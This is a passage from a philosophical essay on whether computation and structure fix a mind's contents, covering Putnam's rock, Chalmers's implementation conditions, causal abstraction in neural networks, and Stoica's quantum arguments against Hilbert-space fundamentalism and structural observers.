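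Chalmers shows that the requirement excludes less than one might expect. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably goes through states 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a dial, which stays wherever it is set. We can write [2, 1] for the state in which the clock is at 2 and the dial at 1. We map [1, 1] to A, [2, 1] to B, [3, 1] to A, and so on. This run never reaches C or D, so we use another dial setting for them, mapping [1, 2] to C and [2, 2] to D. This mapping makes it true that if the rock had been in C, it would have gone to D. Any system with a dial and a clock that never runs out therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock, and a mark on the rock as the dial.

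Inputs make this harder, because the next state then depends on what happens to the system. But a system with a dial and a record of all its past inputs implements every automaton with the same input-output behavior. Chalmers compares two programs that print 0 whatever number they receive. One prints it immediately, while the other first works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. A machine that just prints 0, records the numbers it receives and holds a dial in position implements both. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it with automata of this kind. The construction works because we are free to group physical states however we like, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) also notes.

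### States with independent parts

Chalmers's solution is the combinatorial-state automaton, in which each state is a list of components, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and the next value of each component depends on the present values of the others. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a distinct region of the system, and if every combination of their values would lead to the next combination that the automaton specifies.

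A list of past inputs no longer helps. If we put a copy of the list in each region, then changed one copy and left the others alone, the components would no longer combine in the right way. To avoid this, each region would have to record the previous contents of every region. With three regions, each record would at least triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. With as many parts as a brain has, the system would outgrow the universe in a fraction of a second. So rocks and walls do not implement anything as complicated as a mind.

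Chalmers admits that his definition still counts the impossibly large systems as implementations. He would like to exclude them, perhaps by requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves open how to state this. He also calls the rule about distinct regions somewhat arbitrary. Computers often move a stored value from one place to another, and it would be strange if that stopped them from carrying out the computation. But some such rule is necessary, because without it a "part" could be any grouping of the system's total states, and every system that implemented the simpler kind of automaton would also implement the one with parts.

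Research on neural networks suggests that a rule of the right strength is hard to find. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that determines whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious method is to check each pair and compare the results. Researchers could not find separate groups of neurons that carried out these steps, but they did find the steps after a rotation, which replaces the activity of single neurons with weighted mixtures of the activity of many. When they altered one of these mixtures, the network's answer changed as the method predicts. The steps are spread across shared neurons, but that alone seems a poor reason to deny that the network uses this method.

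But once we allow mixtures, we have to decide which ones. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if every translation of this kind is permitted, a network implements every algorithm for its task, provided the network gives the right answers, is large enough and passes information between its layers more or less one to one. Requirements about what would have happened under other conditions don't block this result, because the contrived variables respond to interventions exactly as the algorithm specifies.

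Many people first object to Putnam that "s₁ or s₃" isn't a real state of the rock. Chalmers doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states could answer Putnam, and thinks the line has to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. Someone who agrees with Lewis that nature divides things into kinds can draw such a line. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* mentions this option, along with an independent theory of what inner states represent, but notes that both go beyond a purely interventionist view of causation. An account that relies on naturalness is also no longer purely structural, as with the replies to Newman.

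The post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* argues that these examples fail because of computational complexity. To read a good chess move off the states of a rock, we would probably have to work out the move ourselves while constructing the mapping, so the rock contributes nothing. This is a useful test of whether we could use the rock as a chess computer, but it is less clear why it should decide whether the rock has a mind. That shouldn't depend on how much effort anyone would need to discover it. The test also needs a threshold for how much computation the mapping can do before the rock no longer counts.

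### One computation read as another

Stoica's *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (2023) applies the problem to machines that really do compute. One example is a device with a knob (positions a and b), a switch (positions c and d) and a pointer. The pointer shows y when the knob is at b and the switch is at c, and x otherwise. If b, c and y stand for "true", the pointer shows "true" only when both inputs are true, so the device computes AND. If a, d and x stand for "true" instead, the pointer shows "true" when at least one input is true, so the device computes OR. Stoica considers all eight ways of assigning "true" and "false" equally correct.

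His main theorem extends this to whole computations. Suppose a machine stores 1 if its camera detects a table and 0 if it doesn't, keeps that record, and counts its own steps. Its two possible runs never reach the same state because their records always differ. If we exchange each state in one run with the state at the same step in the other, every transition is preserved, including those in the run that didn't take place. We can therefore read the machine's final state after detecting a table as its final state after detecting none. With n bits of input there are 2ⁿ possible runs, and the same method turns any of them into any other. Stoica concludes that an AI trained on the history of our world could equally be read as one trained on the history of the *Star Wars* universe.

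The exchange relabels the input as well as the record, so the two still agree and the machine doesn't yet have a false memory. The result is closer to Putnam's permutations, in which words change their reference but sentences stay true. A causal theorist would say that the record is about a table because a table caused it, whatever we call the state. Stoica answers that connections to the outside don't select a unique reading either. He imagines clients who send a server different problems that happen to look identical once encrypted. The server does one calculation and sends everyone the same reply, which each client decrypts to find the answer to their own problem. One process does seem to have several contents here, but each content has its own causal route through a particular client's key. The woman's memory of her table has no comparable set of routes.

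Stoica also wrote a program to show that the alternative computations really take place. The task is to divide three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin fairly between two people. The program checks only the division in which one person gets everything, and finds a difference of 60 cents. Stoica then transforms this result into the correct one for any other division, including the fair ones. For example, if the first person keeps the 25-cent coin and one 5-cent coin, the difference is zero. But to get from 60 to 0, the transformation adds up the coins that change hands, which total 30 cents, and subtracts twice that amount. Stoica expects the objection that he is undoing one calculation and performing another, and replies that he applies the transformation in a single step. That step still includes the arithmetic, so the example gives little reason to think that the original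 run had already found the fair division.

He then invites readers to test whether their own minds are computations. If every reading of a brain's activity were a mind, one brain would support a mind for each state it could be in. Most of these minds would have wildly inconsistent beliefs. One might believe, for instance, that it lived on the tenth floor of a one-storey house. A reader with mostly consistent beliefs would have to be extraordinarily lucky to be one of the exceptions. Stoica concludes that the other readings are not minds, and that computation is therefore not enough for a mind.

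The calculation gives every reading equal weight because, Stoica argues, the exchanges treat all the runs alike. But the exchanges preserve only transitions between whole states, and they generally scramble the parts. Anyone who accepts Chalmers's condition about independent parts can therefore deny that most of the readings are minds. Stoica objects that computer scientists can't accept such a condition, because a universal computer can simulate machines whose parts are quite unlike its own. The objection seems right about computation in the broad sense, but it doesn't refute a functionalist who thinks a mind needs a more specific causal organisation. Stoica left that possibility for a later article.

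### Relabelling and intervention

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), by Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind, revives Searle's objection in a new form. It argues that physics contains no symbols until a conscious "mapmaker" divides continuous processes into meaningful states, so computation can't produce consciousness. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept part of this argument. The same series of voltages can represent Beethoven's Fifth or a list of share prices, and nothing in the voltages favours either interpretation. But whether a voltage switches a transistor doesn't depend on how anyone interprets it.

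Ma and Kanai hold that if consciousness is computational, it depends on computational structure that a system has in its own right. They propose two necessary conditions. First, the relevant property must stay the same when we rename the system's variables without changing how they behave, just as a triangle keeps its angles when we rotate the axes. Second, the property must show up under intervention, which means that the variables constrain one another and changing one has characteristic effects on the rest. A network that settles into stored patterns meets both conditions. If we disturb one node slightly, the others restore the pattern. A table that lists the network's outputs gives the same answers, but nothing in it would respond this way. Ma and Kanai don't claim that meeting these conditions is enough to make a system conscious.

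To apply the conditions, someone first has to decide where the system ends, which variables describe it and which interventions count. Ma and Kanai concede that the system doesn't make these choices. They argue that the choices are still not arbitrary because, unlike labels, a bad set of variables leads to false predictions about interventions. But the contrived variables in Sutter and colleagues' theorem make no false predictions, so it is hard to see how experiments could exclude them. After these choices, we still need a criterion for the right level of detail, and Ma and Kanai acknowledge that different criteria may select different levels in the same system.

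Surviving relabelling also doesn't select a single structure. It selects a class of isomorphic ones. An example from Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, makes this easy to check. A system has two registers, x and y, each containing 0 or 1, and receives an input u, which is also 0 or 1. At every step,

x′ = y and y′ = x ⊕ u,

where x ⊕ u is 1 if exactly one of x and u is 1, and otherwise 0. Now exchange 0 and 1 in both registers and leave the input alone. The equations keep exactly the same form, and so do the effects of every intervention, once we relabel the interventions and outputs to match. If 1 in a register recorded that there was a table and 0 that there wasn't, a property that survived relabelling could tell us that the two records are opposites, but not which is which.

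This may be enough for a theory of consciousness, since isomorphic systems have the same experiences on a structural account. Knowledge requires more, because the woman's memory has to be of a table. Ma and Kanai leave room for an answer by allowing the structure to include causal relations to the surroundings, but they don't decide whether those relations help determine what a system computes.

It is also uncertain whether there is always just one such class. *Canonical Functionalism* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) defines a system's functional structure by its responses to all possible inputs, and this structure is unique up to isomorphism. But under this definition, a complete lookup table has the same structure as the brain it imitates. To separate the two, Kanai and Ma's later definition includes interventions on the inner parts, and they describe the uniqueness of this richer structure as an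 open question.

All these proposals take a system's physical quantities as given. Chalmers requires the system's parts to occupy distinct regions, which presupposes a fact about where things are. In Stoica's quantum argument, copies of an observer also exist in descriptions of the world where other quantities count as positions, and each description has its own regions.

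## Does quantum theory's structure fix which quantities are positions?

In quantum theory, a single vector in an abstract space represents the whole state of the world, and physicists specify separately which mathematical quantities are positions. With this extra information, they can read the vector as describing a world with a table in the corner of a kitchen. If the theory's structure determined which quantities are positions, that structure would be enough to place a structural observer in a definite kitchen. Otherwise, the same structure might also describe a world where the table is somewhere else.

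### States, observables and the law of change

The simplest quantum system is a qubit. Take a particle that we can find in either of two boxes, left or right. Its state vector is

|ψ⟩ = a|L⟩ + b|R⟩,

where a and b are complex numbers and |a|² + |b|² = 1. Someone who looks for the particle finds it on the left with probability |a|² and on the right with probability |b|². The vectors |L⟩ and |R⟩ form a basis, which means that they are perpendicular, have length 1, and combine to give every other vector. All these combinations together make up the particle's Hilbert space.

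The same space has many other bases, such as

|E₀⟩ = (|L⟩ + |R⟩)/√2 and |E₁⟩ = (|L⟩ − |R⟩)/√2.

The vector |L⟩ has components 1 and 0 in the basis of boxes, but 1/√2 and 1/√2 in the basis of |E₀⟩ and |E₁⟩, because |L⟩ = (|E₀⟩ + |E₁⟩)/√2. In the same way, an arrow on a sheet of paper has different coordinates if we draw the axes differently. A bare Hilbert space has no preferred basis, and its structure doesn't distinguish one unit vector from another.

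An observable is an operator that represents a measurable property. The particle's position operator x multiplies |L⟩ by −1 and |R⟩ by +1, and we read −1 as "left" and +1 as "right". These numbers are the operator's eigenvalues, and |L⟩ and |R⟩ are its eigenvectors.

The Hamiltonian H is the operator that represents energy, and it also generates change. Suppose that |E₀⟩ has energy 0 and |E₁⟩ has energy 1. In suitable units, the law of change multiplies a component with energy E by e^(−iEt) after a time t. A particle that starts on the left therefore has the state

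|ψ(t)⟩ = (|E₀⟩ + e^(−it)|E₁⟩)/√2.

At t = π, the factor e^(−it) equals −1 and the state is |R⟩. At t = 2π it is |L⟩ again, so the particle goes back and forth between the boxes.

A unitary transformation S, like a rotation, preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. If we replace every vector |ψ⟩ by S|ψ⟩ and every operator A by SAS†, where S† undoes S, all the relations among them stay the same. If S also commutes with H, meaning SH = HS or equivalently SHS† = H, then S is law-preserving, because the law of change keeps its form.

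Two particles, each of which can be found in a left or right box, have a state space with four basis vectors: |LL⟩, |LR⟩, |RL⟩ and |RR⟩. In the state (|LL⟩ + |RR⟩)/√2, the particles are entangled. We always find them on the same side, but neither has a state vector of its own. The entanglement depends on how we divide the four-dimensional space into two qubits. We could instead let one qubit represent whether the particles are on the same side or different sides, and the other the plus or minus sign between the two terms. The first qubit is then in the state "same" and the second in the state "plus", so they are not entangled.

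A division of this kind is called a tensor product structure. Changing the basis within a subsystem or reordering the subsystems leaves the division the same, but many different divisions are still possible. Specifying one takes 9 numbers for two qubits and more than a million for ten.

### A vector and a list of energies

In *Mad-Dog Everettianism* (2018), Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh proposed that the world consists of nothing but a vector in Hilbert space, which changes according to a Hamiltonian. They started from the many-worlds interpretation, in which the state vector always changes smoothly and every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the world. They then removed everything else, including the usual list of which operators are positions. Carroll called the view Hilbert-space fundamentalism in *Reality as a Vector in Hilbert Space* (2021). Without a preferred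 basis, a Hamiltonian is only a list of energies, so on this view the laws of physics consist of that list. Space, particles and fields have to emerge from the list and the vector.

Part of the motive comes from how physicists build quantum theories. They usually start with classical particles or fields in space and follow a recipe to turn them into operators, but two quite different starting points can sometimes lead to the same quantum theory. In one well-known case, the basic particles are bosons in one classical model and fermions in the other. In another, the two models have different numbers of spatial dimensions. Carroll concludes that we shouldn't expect the fundamental description to mention either starting point, because nature did not begin with a classical theory.

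Carroll also offers a reason to think familiar things could emerge from so little. In Newtonian physics, one point in a space of 6N dimensions represents the state of N particles. We nevertheless say the particles are in three-dimensional space, because nearby particles affect each other strongly and because we see N particles when we look. Three-dimensional space is therefore a good description of how the system behaves, even if we didn't assume it at the start. For quantum theory, Carroll looks for the division into subsystems that makes the behaviour simplest. He thinks whatever emerges this way is as real as tables and chairs.

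This is close to the most radical form of ontic structural realism. Everything in the theory gets its character only from the relations between the vector and the Hamiltonian. *Realism about the Wave Function* (2018) notes that this makes ordinary objects hard to recover, since Hilbert space contains no space or time and the world's vector is just like every other vector.

### Locality from the energy spectrum

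Carroll relied on a theorem from *Locality from the Spectrum*, by Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017). In the real world, things interact directly with only a few others at a time, but a Hamiltonian for ten qubits could in principle contain terms that involve all ten at once. A Hamiltonian is K-local, relative to a division into subsystems, if no term involves more than K of them. Cotler, Penington and Ranard argued that if some division makes a Hamiltonian local in this sense, its list of energies almost always determines a unique local description.

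Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio (2025), in *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory*, set out what the theorem assumes. The subsystems must all have the same number of dimensions, K must be small enough, and at least one Hamiltonian of the relevant kind must have a unique local description. Cotler and his co-authors did not prove that such a Hamiltonian exists in general, but they found numerical evidence for it in small cases. Under these assumptions, exceptions have measure zero, so a Hamiltonian picked at random has probability zero of being one. Exceptions still exist, such as a standard model of a row of magnets, which has two local descriptions whose variables are related in a complicated way.

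K-locality is also weaker than locality in space. Newtonian gravity acts between every pair of bodies at any distance, yet the law is 2-local because each of its terms involves only two bodies.

The more important qualification is that the theorem does not select a unique division into subsystems. It determines what the Hamiltonian looks like when we write it in terms of subsystems, including how they interact, but every law-preserving transformation of a suitable division gives another that is just as suitable. Carroll called this remaining freedom "irrelevant internal transformations". Soulas and colleagues reply that these transformations matter once we include the state vector. For example, Carroll proposes to define two regions of space as close together if they are strongly entangled. But two divisions that are equally good for the Hamiltonian can give the same state vector different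 entanglement, and so lead to different geometries.

Physicists are still looking for subsystems in this way. *Causality from the spectrum* (Kushwaha, Loizeau and colleagues, 2026) extends the search to the order of causes and effects.

### Other quantities that could be positions

Stoica (2021), in *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure*, argued that this freedom is fatal to Hilbert-space fundamentalism. The particle in two boxes shows why. Let S leave |E₀⟩ alone and multiply |E₁⟩ by i. S commutes with H, because it changes neither the energy eigenvectors' directions nor their energies. Now define

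x′ = SxS†.

This operator has the same eigenvalues as x, −1 and +1, and the same relation to H. But a particle in the state |L⟩ is certainly on the left if x represents position, and equally likely to be on the left or the right if x′ does.

The argument is the same for realistic particles. Suppose the Hamiltonian is H = p²/2m + V(x), where p is momentum, m is mass, and V is the energy that a particle has because of its position. If S commutes with H, then

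H = SHS† = p′²/2m + V(x′),

with p′ = SpS†. The new quantities obey the same law, with the same mass and the same forces. Nothing in their relations to one another or to the Hamiltonian reveals that x is position and x′ is not.

Almost all transformations that leave the Hamiltonian H unchanged also change the division into subsystems. We can multiply each energy eigenvector by its own phase, a complex number of length 1, without affecting H. For ten qubits, this gives 1,024 phases to choose freely, whereas the transformations that leave a given division into ten qubits intact have only 31 free parameters.

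Lewis's answer to Putnam, that the permuted referents are unnatural, is harder to use here, because x′ enters the law of physics just as simply as x does. Insisting that only x is natural would add a fact beyond the Hilbert space, the Hamiltonian and the vector, and Hilbert-space fundamentalists say there are no such facts.

### Swapping the result of a measurement

Stoica (2025), in *The prince and the pauper*, gives a more complex example than the two-box one. Edward bases his investments on the results of quantum measurements. If a qubit gives the result +, he becomes rich, and if it gives −, he becomes poor. Stoica argues that the same Hamiltonian and state vector describe both the world where Edward is rich and the world where he is poor.

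The proof uses the standard model of measurement. A represents the property being measured, and its possible values are λ. The measuring device has a pointer at position ζ on a dial. The operator p is the pointer's momentum, which generates movement along the dial. During the measurement, the Hamiltonian is

H = −gA⊗p,

where g is the strength of the interaction and ⊗ indicates that A acts on the measured system and p on the pointer. Write |λ, ζ⟩ for the state in which the property has the value λ and the pointer is at ζ. The derivation then takes five steps:

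1. After a time t, the law of change turns |λ, ζ⟩ into |λ, ζ − gλt⟩. The pointer moves at a rate that depends on λ, so we can work out λ from where it ends up.
2. Define S as the transformation that turns |λ, ζ⟩ into |−λ, −ζ⟩.
3. If we apply S and then wait for a time t, we get |−λ, −ζ + gλt⟩.
4. If we wait first and then apply S to |λ, ζ − gλt⟩, we also get |−λ, −ζ + gλt⟩.
5. The order makes no difference for any state or any time during the measurement, so S commutes with H.

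S reverses the signs of both A and p, and the two minus signs cancel in the Hamiltonian, so the law is unchanged. Suppose the pointer starts at 0 and the measurement lasts for a time T. If the value is λ, the final state is |λ, −gλT⟩. S turns this into |−λ, gλT⟩, which is the final state for the opposite value.

S acts on the measured system and the pointer separately, so it leaves the division between them intact. Hilbert-space fundamentalism would therefore remain ambiguous even if we added the correct subsystems to it. With n independent measurements, we can reverse any selection of the results, which gives 2ⁿ different combinations of results.

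Stoica also proves a version for properties whose value can be any real number. If we multiply both λ and ζ by the same factor, the Hamiltonian again stays the same, and a suitable factor turns any nonzero result into any other nonzero result. Since seeing where something is works like measuring its position, he concludes that the ambiguity extends to what we observe with the naked eye.

Each of these results depends on a simplified model. For the swap, every value λ must have a counterpart −λ with equally many independent states. The interaction has a constant strength during the measurement and is negligible at other times. Stoica uses a form of quantum theory that accounts separately for the changes the system and the device would undergo on their own, so the model leaves them out. A single "ready" vector represents the device and everything else in the universe, including Edward.

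That last simplification matters most. In the model, the two results are mirror images, and nothing in the Hamiltonian connects either of them with money. To turn a rich Edward into a poor one, S would also have to preserve the laws that govern his bank, his broker and his body. The lemma doesn't show that such a transformation exists, and a law-preserving transformation can't change the probability of any energy, which limits what it can do. The lemma proves only that the relation between a system and the device that measures it need not reveal which result occurred.

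### Is the world the same at all times?

Stoica (2026), in *No change in Hilbert space fundamentalism*, offers a much shorter argument. If the Hilbert space, the Hamiltonian and the state vector describe the world completely, then two such triples describe the same physical reality whenever they are isomorphic. Here that means that some unitary transformation turns one into the other. Let U be the transformation that the law of change itself produces over a time t. U commutes with H, because the energies are the same throughout. Therefore

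UHU† = H and U|ψ(0)⟩ = |ψ(t)⟩.

So the triple at time 0 is isomorphic to the triple at time t. Hilbert-space fundamentalism then implies that the world is the same at both times, but we observe that it changes. Elsewhere, Stoica asks how the world today could be isomorphic to the world of the dinosaurs.

In the two-box example, the particle is on the left at time 0 and on the right at time π. We can't tell this from the Hamiltonian and the state vector alone. Each energy has a probability of one half at all times, and only the phase between the two components changes. We can't say which phase means "left" until we choose a position operator.

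If we choose the position operator at time 0 and then keep it, we add information that the triple doesn't contain. Stoica argues that nothing in the triple makes time 0 special. If a rule selects x from the triple at time 0, the same rule will select a transformed operator at time t, and the particle will seem not to have moved.

Stoica accepts that the argument doesn't affect a more modest view, on which the triple determines only the laws of physics, since the laws don't change. He regards the theorem of Cotler, Penington and Ranard as an important result about laws. But he doubts that the energies always determine even the laws. In *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"* (2026), he points out that any quantum world containing an ideal clock, an ideal measuring device or a free massless fermion has the same Hamiltonian in a suitable basis, though the interactions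 in these worlds can be quite different. The examples need infinitely many dimensions, however, and Carroll argues from the finite entropy of black holes that the observable universe needs only finitely many.

### A unique division into subsystems

Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio believe that Stoica's general argument contains a mistake. S must act on the state vector as well as on the division into subsystems to preserve all their relations. If we transform only the division, the original and transformed divisions have the same relation to H but may have different relations to |ψ⟩. Stoica's method therefore doesn't show that H and |ψ⟩ together fail to select a division.

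Soulas and colleagues go on to prove that they can select one. Their construction works as follows:

1. Start with |ψ⟩ and apply H to it repeatedly, which gives |ψ⟩, H|ψ⟩, H²|ψ⟩ and so on. If no two energies are equal and |ψ⟩ has a component at every energy, these vectors combine to give every vector in the space. Each vector therefore has an address in terms of H and |ψ⟩. In the two-box example with |ψ⟩ = |L⟩, the address of |R⟩ is |ψ⟩ − 2H|ψ⟩.
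2. For every address, specify how entangled each subsystem should be with the rest. The measure is a number called the entanglement entropy, which is 0 when there is no entanglement.
3. Suppose that two divisions both match this list of numbers. They must then agree about which vectors have no entanglement at all.
4. A unitary transformation that always turns such vectors into other such vectors can only act on each subsystem separately, apart from changing their order. So the two divisions are the same.

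The proof applies to spaces with finitely many dimensions and requires us to know the number and size of the subsystems in advance. Most lists of numbers don't match any division into subsystems. Soulas and his co-authors admit that their condition has less physical meaning than locality, and present the theorem as a proof of principle that should encourage a search for better conditions.

They combine the theorem with a view about what uniqueness should mean. On their relational reading, a structure is identified only by its relations to other structures. If a single transformation turns one Hamiltonian, state vector and division into another such set, both sets make the same predictions and so are the same theory. They think Stoica counts divisions as different in an absolute sense, even when nothing distinguishes them.

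### Can entanglement still change?

Stoica rejects this account of his work. He says he counts two structures as different only if they would lead to observable differences. His 2021 theorem is that no structure can both be unique and have a relation to the state vector that changes in an observable way. He did not claim that nothing unique can emerge, and the article gives examples of unique structures that fail the second condition.

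He then asks how the new division behaves over time. The list of numbers includes the entanglement of |ψ⟩ itself, so if we repeat the construction an hour later with the same list, the division will have changed but the new state vector will have exactly the same entanglement as the old one.

A simple rule for the two-box example has the same effect. Let position be the operator with eigenvalues −1 and +1 for which the present state is definitely "left". There is exactly one such operator at any moment, so the rule gives a unique answer. But it always gives the same news about the particle:

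| Time | State vector | Position, keeping x | Position, applying the rule again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | \|L⟩ | left | left |
| π/2 | (\|E₀⟩ − i\|E₁⟩)/√2 | even chances | left |
| π | \|R⟩ | right | left |

According to Stoica, the construction therefore faces a trilemma. The list of numbers could change over time in the way needed to keep the division the same, but then it would not be invariant. We could carry out the construction at one moment and keep the result, but nothing in the theory selects that moment. Or we could keep the list fixed and apply it at every moment, but then entanglement would never change, contrary to what physicists observe.

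Stoica also objects that we can choose any division, enter its entanglement numbers in the list, and get the same division back. The Hamiltonian and the state vector don't favour one division over another. He compares the procedure to writing down the electron's mass by hand and then announcing that it has emerged. The objection seems right, so a condition with independent physical support, such as locality, would be worth much more than the list.

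The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because their claims can both be true. Soulas and his co-authors prove that a fixed Hamiltonian and a fixed state vector can serve as a complete frame of reference, so that with the right list we can identify any division. Stoica shows that we can't apply the same list afresh at every moment and still describe a changing world.

Stoica and his opponents disagree about which relations are fundamental. Stoica compares Hilbert-space fundamentalism to affine geometry, which deals with straight lines and parallels but not with distances or angles. There, the triangle formed by three stars is equivalent to the Bermuda Triangle. Euclidean geometry distinguishes them because it includes distances, and Stoica thinks physics needs positions and subsystems for the same reason. On this view, a relationalist can hold that the relations to position are among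 the basic ones. The comparison explains his view well, but it can't establish that position is basic, which his opponents deny. He argues for that from the fact that the world changes.

### Change within a whole history

A defender of Hilbert-space fundamentalism could answer that change is a relation between moments, so we should look for it in the whole history of the state vector rather than in the state at any one moment. Similarly, all the points on a circle are alike, since a rotation can take any of them to any other, but some pairs of points are further apart than others.

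The history of a state vector contains relations of this kind. In the two-box example, if we find out how far the state at time t has moved from the state at time 0, we get

|⟨ψ(0)|ψ(t)⟩|² = cos²(t/2).

This number is 1 when the two vectors are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. It falls from 1 at time 0 to 0 at time π and then rises again. We can calculate it without knowing which operator is position, and applying the same unitary transformation to the whole history doesn't change it. So the structure does include the fact that something changes and changes back.

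This answer fits Carroll's version of the view, since he describes a vector that evolves in time and treats time as fundamental. It also gives a harmless meaning to the claim that the triples at times 0 and t describe the same reality. The Hamiltonian and the state at any one time determine the states at all other times, so the two triples specify the same history, just as the positions and velocities of the planets on two different dates specify the same solar system.

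The trilemma also loses much of its force. Suppose a rule about whole histories selects a family of position operators rather than a single one, each a time-evolved version of the others. If we read the history with x′ = UxU†, where U is the evolution over a time s, we get at time t exactly what we would get with x at time t − s. Both readings contain the same events in the same order, with only the dates changed. Clocks and memories shift along with everything else. If a woman sees her kitchen table when the clock on the wall shows noon on one reading, she also does on the other. So it doesn't matter that the structure doesn't determine which reading is right.

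Stoica would probably object that such a rule still doesn't specify what the world is like now. But "now" may work like "here". A map of a country can be complete without marking where its reader is standing. Someone who thinks the present is special in a deeper way won't accept this comparison, but they already believe a list of relations between moments leaves something out.

The answer works less well against the general argument about position. In the two-box example, every law-preserving transformation amounts to a time shift, apart from an overall phase that makes no physical difference. Larger systems have far more of these transformations, and a time shift is only one way of varying the phases. Most of the others change more than the dates. For example, the one that reverses a measurement produces a reading in which the pointer moves the other way from the start. Looking at the whole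 history does not remove this ambiguity, because both readings cover the whole history.

A physical condition, such as a requirement that large objects behave roughly classically, might still exclude the unwanted readings. In *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds*, Adil, Rudolph and colleagues (2024) look systematically for divisions that meet such a condition, and they allow that a single Hamiltonian may have several. As with locality, a condition that depends only on the Hamiltonian can't select just one division. It would also have to involve the state vector, and nobody has yet found a condition that does so and has a clear physical meaning.

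The remaining option is to accept all the readings. The same state vector would then describe many equally real worlds, in addition to the branches of the many-worlds interpretation. Stoica rejects this option because he thinks an observer's memories would then have no correlation with the world.

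## Why would a structural observer's memories fail to match the world?

A woman remembers that there is a red apple on her kitchen table, and she can go and check. Stoica argues that if every reading of the state vector is equally real, she might just as well find a green apple, a pink one or no apple at all. Even the world's complete structure wouldn't tell her which, because the state vector and the operators are the same whether the apple is red or green. The only difference is in which operators represent which properties. In ordinary ignorance, by contrast, she would be missing a detail about the world, such as which of two apples a friend had taken.

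Experiments alone don't settle which operator represents which physical property, because an experiment typically ends with a pointer somewhere on a dial, and to read it we must already know which operator represents the pointer's position. Stoica concludes that the observer has to be part of the account, because observers give operators their physical meaning. If an observer is only a structure, that structure has to supply the meaning, but the same structure also exists in other descriptions of the world.

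A description here is a choice of operators to represent positions, momenta and all other properties. Once we have chosen the position operators, the state vector has one component for each possible arrangement of the particles, and these components make up the wavefunction. Stoica takes an observer's structure to be a pattern in the wavefunction. As *Sentient observers and the ontology of spacetime* defines it, a system O′ is an observer-like structure if its wavefunction in some other description is the same as that of an observer O in ours:

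⟨q′|ψ_O′⟩ = ⟨q|ψ_O⟩,

where q and q′ stand for positions in the two descriptions.

The copy matches the observer particle for particle. Chalmers ruled out rocks by requiring reliable transitions and parts in distinct regions, but these conditions don't rule out the copy because, in its own description, its parts are in different places and affect one another just as the observer's do. Stoica compares this to relativity, where people in uniform motion agree about the laws and no experiment can show who is really at rest. His copies also agree about the laws, but they disagree about which quantities are positions.

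In *Are observers reducible to structures?*, Stoica presents a theorem that observers reducible to structures would know nothing about the external world. The proof has three steps.

### Step one: the same observer, a different apple

Stoica divides the world into the observer, ω, and her environment, ε:

|ψ⟩ = |ψ_ω⟩|ψ_ε⟩.

He says the proof is easy to adapt if the two are entangled. The observer could be just a brain, since she has direct access only to her present state of mind, or we could include the whole room she is in. Let A be the operator for the apple's colour and a the value for red. The apple is red, so A|ψ⟩ = a|ψ⟩, and her memory agrees.

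Now take another possible state, with the same observer and a green apple:

|ψ′⟩ = |ψ_ω⟩|ψ′_ε⟩, where A|ψ′⟩ = a′|ψ′⟩.

The world is not in this state. But for any two unit vectors, there is a unitary transformation that turns one into the other, so some S gives S|ψ′⟩ = |ψ⟩. We can use S to define a new description, in which A′ = SAS† represents colour. Then

A′|ψ⟩ = SAS†|ψ⟩ = SA|ψ′⟩ = a′S|ψ′⟩ = a′|ψ⟩.

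The actual state therefore contains a red apple in the first description and a green one in the second. In the second description, it looks exactly as |ψ′⟩ does in the first, so it also contains a copy of the observer who remembers a red apple.

### Step two: the same law

A copy might discover its mistake if things around it moved strangely. To prevent this, Stoica requires S to commute with the Hamiltonian, so that both descriptions have the same law of change. Stoica (2024) points out in *Asking physics about physicalism, zombies, and consciousness* that the proof would be simpler without this requirement, but the copies would then be wrong about the laws as well as the apple.

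To show that a suitable S exists, Stoica uses his lemma about swapping a measurement's result for the opposite one. He treats seeing a colour as a measurement because he thinks it works like measuring the momentum of light. But the lemma applies only if the possible values come in opposite pairs and each has the same number of independent states.

Stoica deals with the first condition by renumbering the values. Suppose red, green and pink have the values 1, 2 and 3. We can replace A with an operator that has the same eigenvectors but the values −1, +1 and 0. It carries the same information about the apple, but red and green now have opposite values. If red has more independent states than green, he uses a finer property that divides red into smaller groups of states, and picks a group with as many independent states as green.

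In the lemma, the measuring device's record reverses along with the measured property, so a critic can ask whether S leaves the observer's memory unchanged.

### Step three: how many memories are correct?

The first two steps lead to something like the brain in a vat, an observer with the right inner structure and a false memory. The mere possibility of such an observer doesn't show that memories are unreliable. Stoica therefore asks what share of the copies have correct memories:

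P = μ(consistent) / [μ(consistent) + μ(inconsistent)].

Here μ measures the size of a set of environments. One set contains the environments consistent with the observer's memory, and the other contains those inconsistent with it. Both include only environments that law-preserving transformations can produce from the actual state.

Stoica argues that μ must be uniform. Any other measure would favour some descriptions over others, and a structural account gives no reason to do so. But if μ is uniform, P is also the probability that someone who knew nothing about the kitchen would guess correctly.

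A simple case with two colours shows how this works. Suppose the apple has only two basis states, |R⟩ for red and |G⟩ for green, with the same energy, and doesn't interact with the observer. Let the colour operator C have the value +1 for red and −1 for green. Let S exchange |R⟩ and |G⟩ and leave the observer as she is. In this case S does commute with the Hamiltonian, and SCS† = −C. If the apple's actual state is |R⟩ and the observer remembers red, the two descriptions compare as follows:

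| Operator that represents colour | Colour in memory | Colour of the apple | Is the memory correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | red | red | yes |
| −C | red | green | no |

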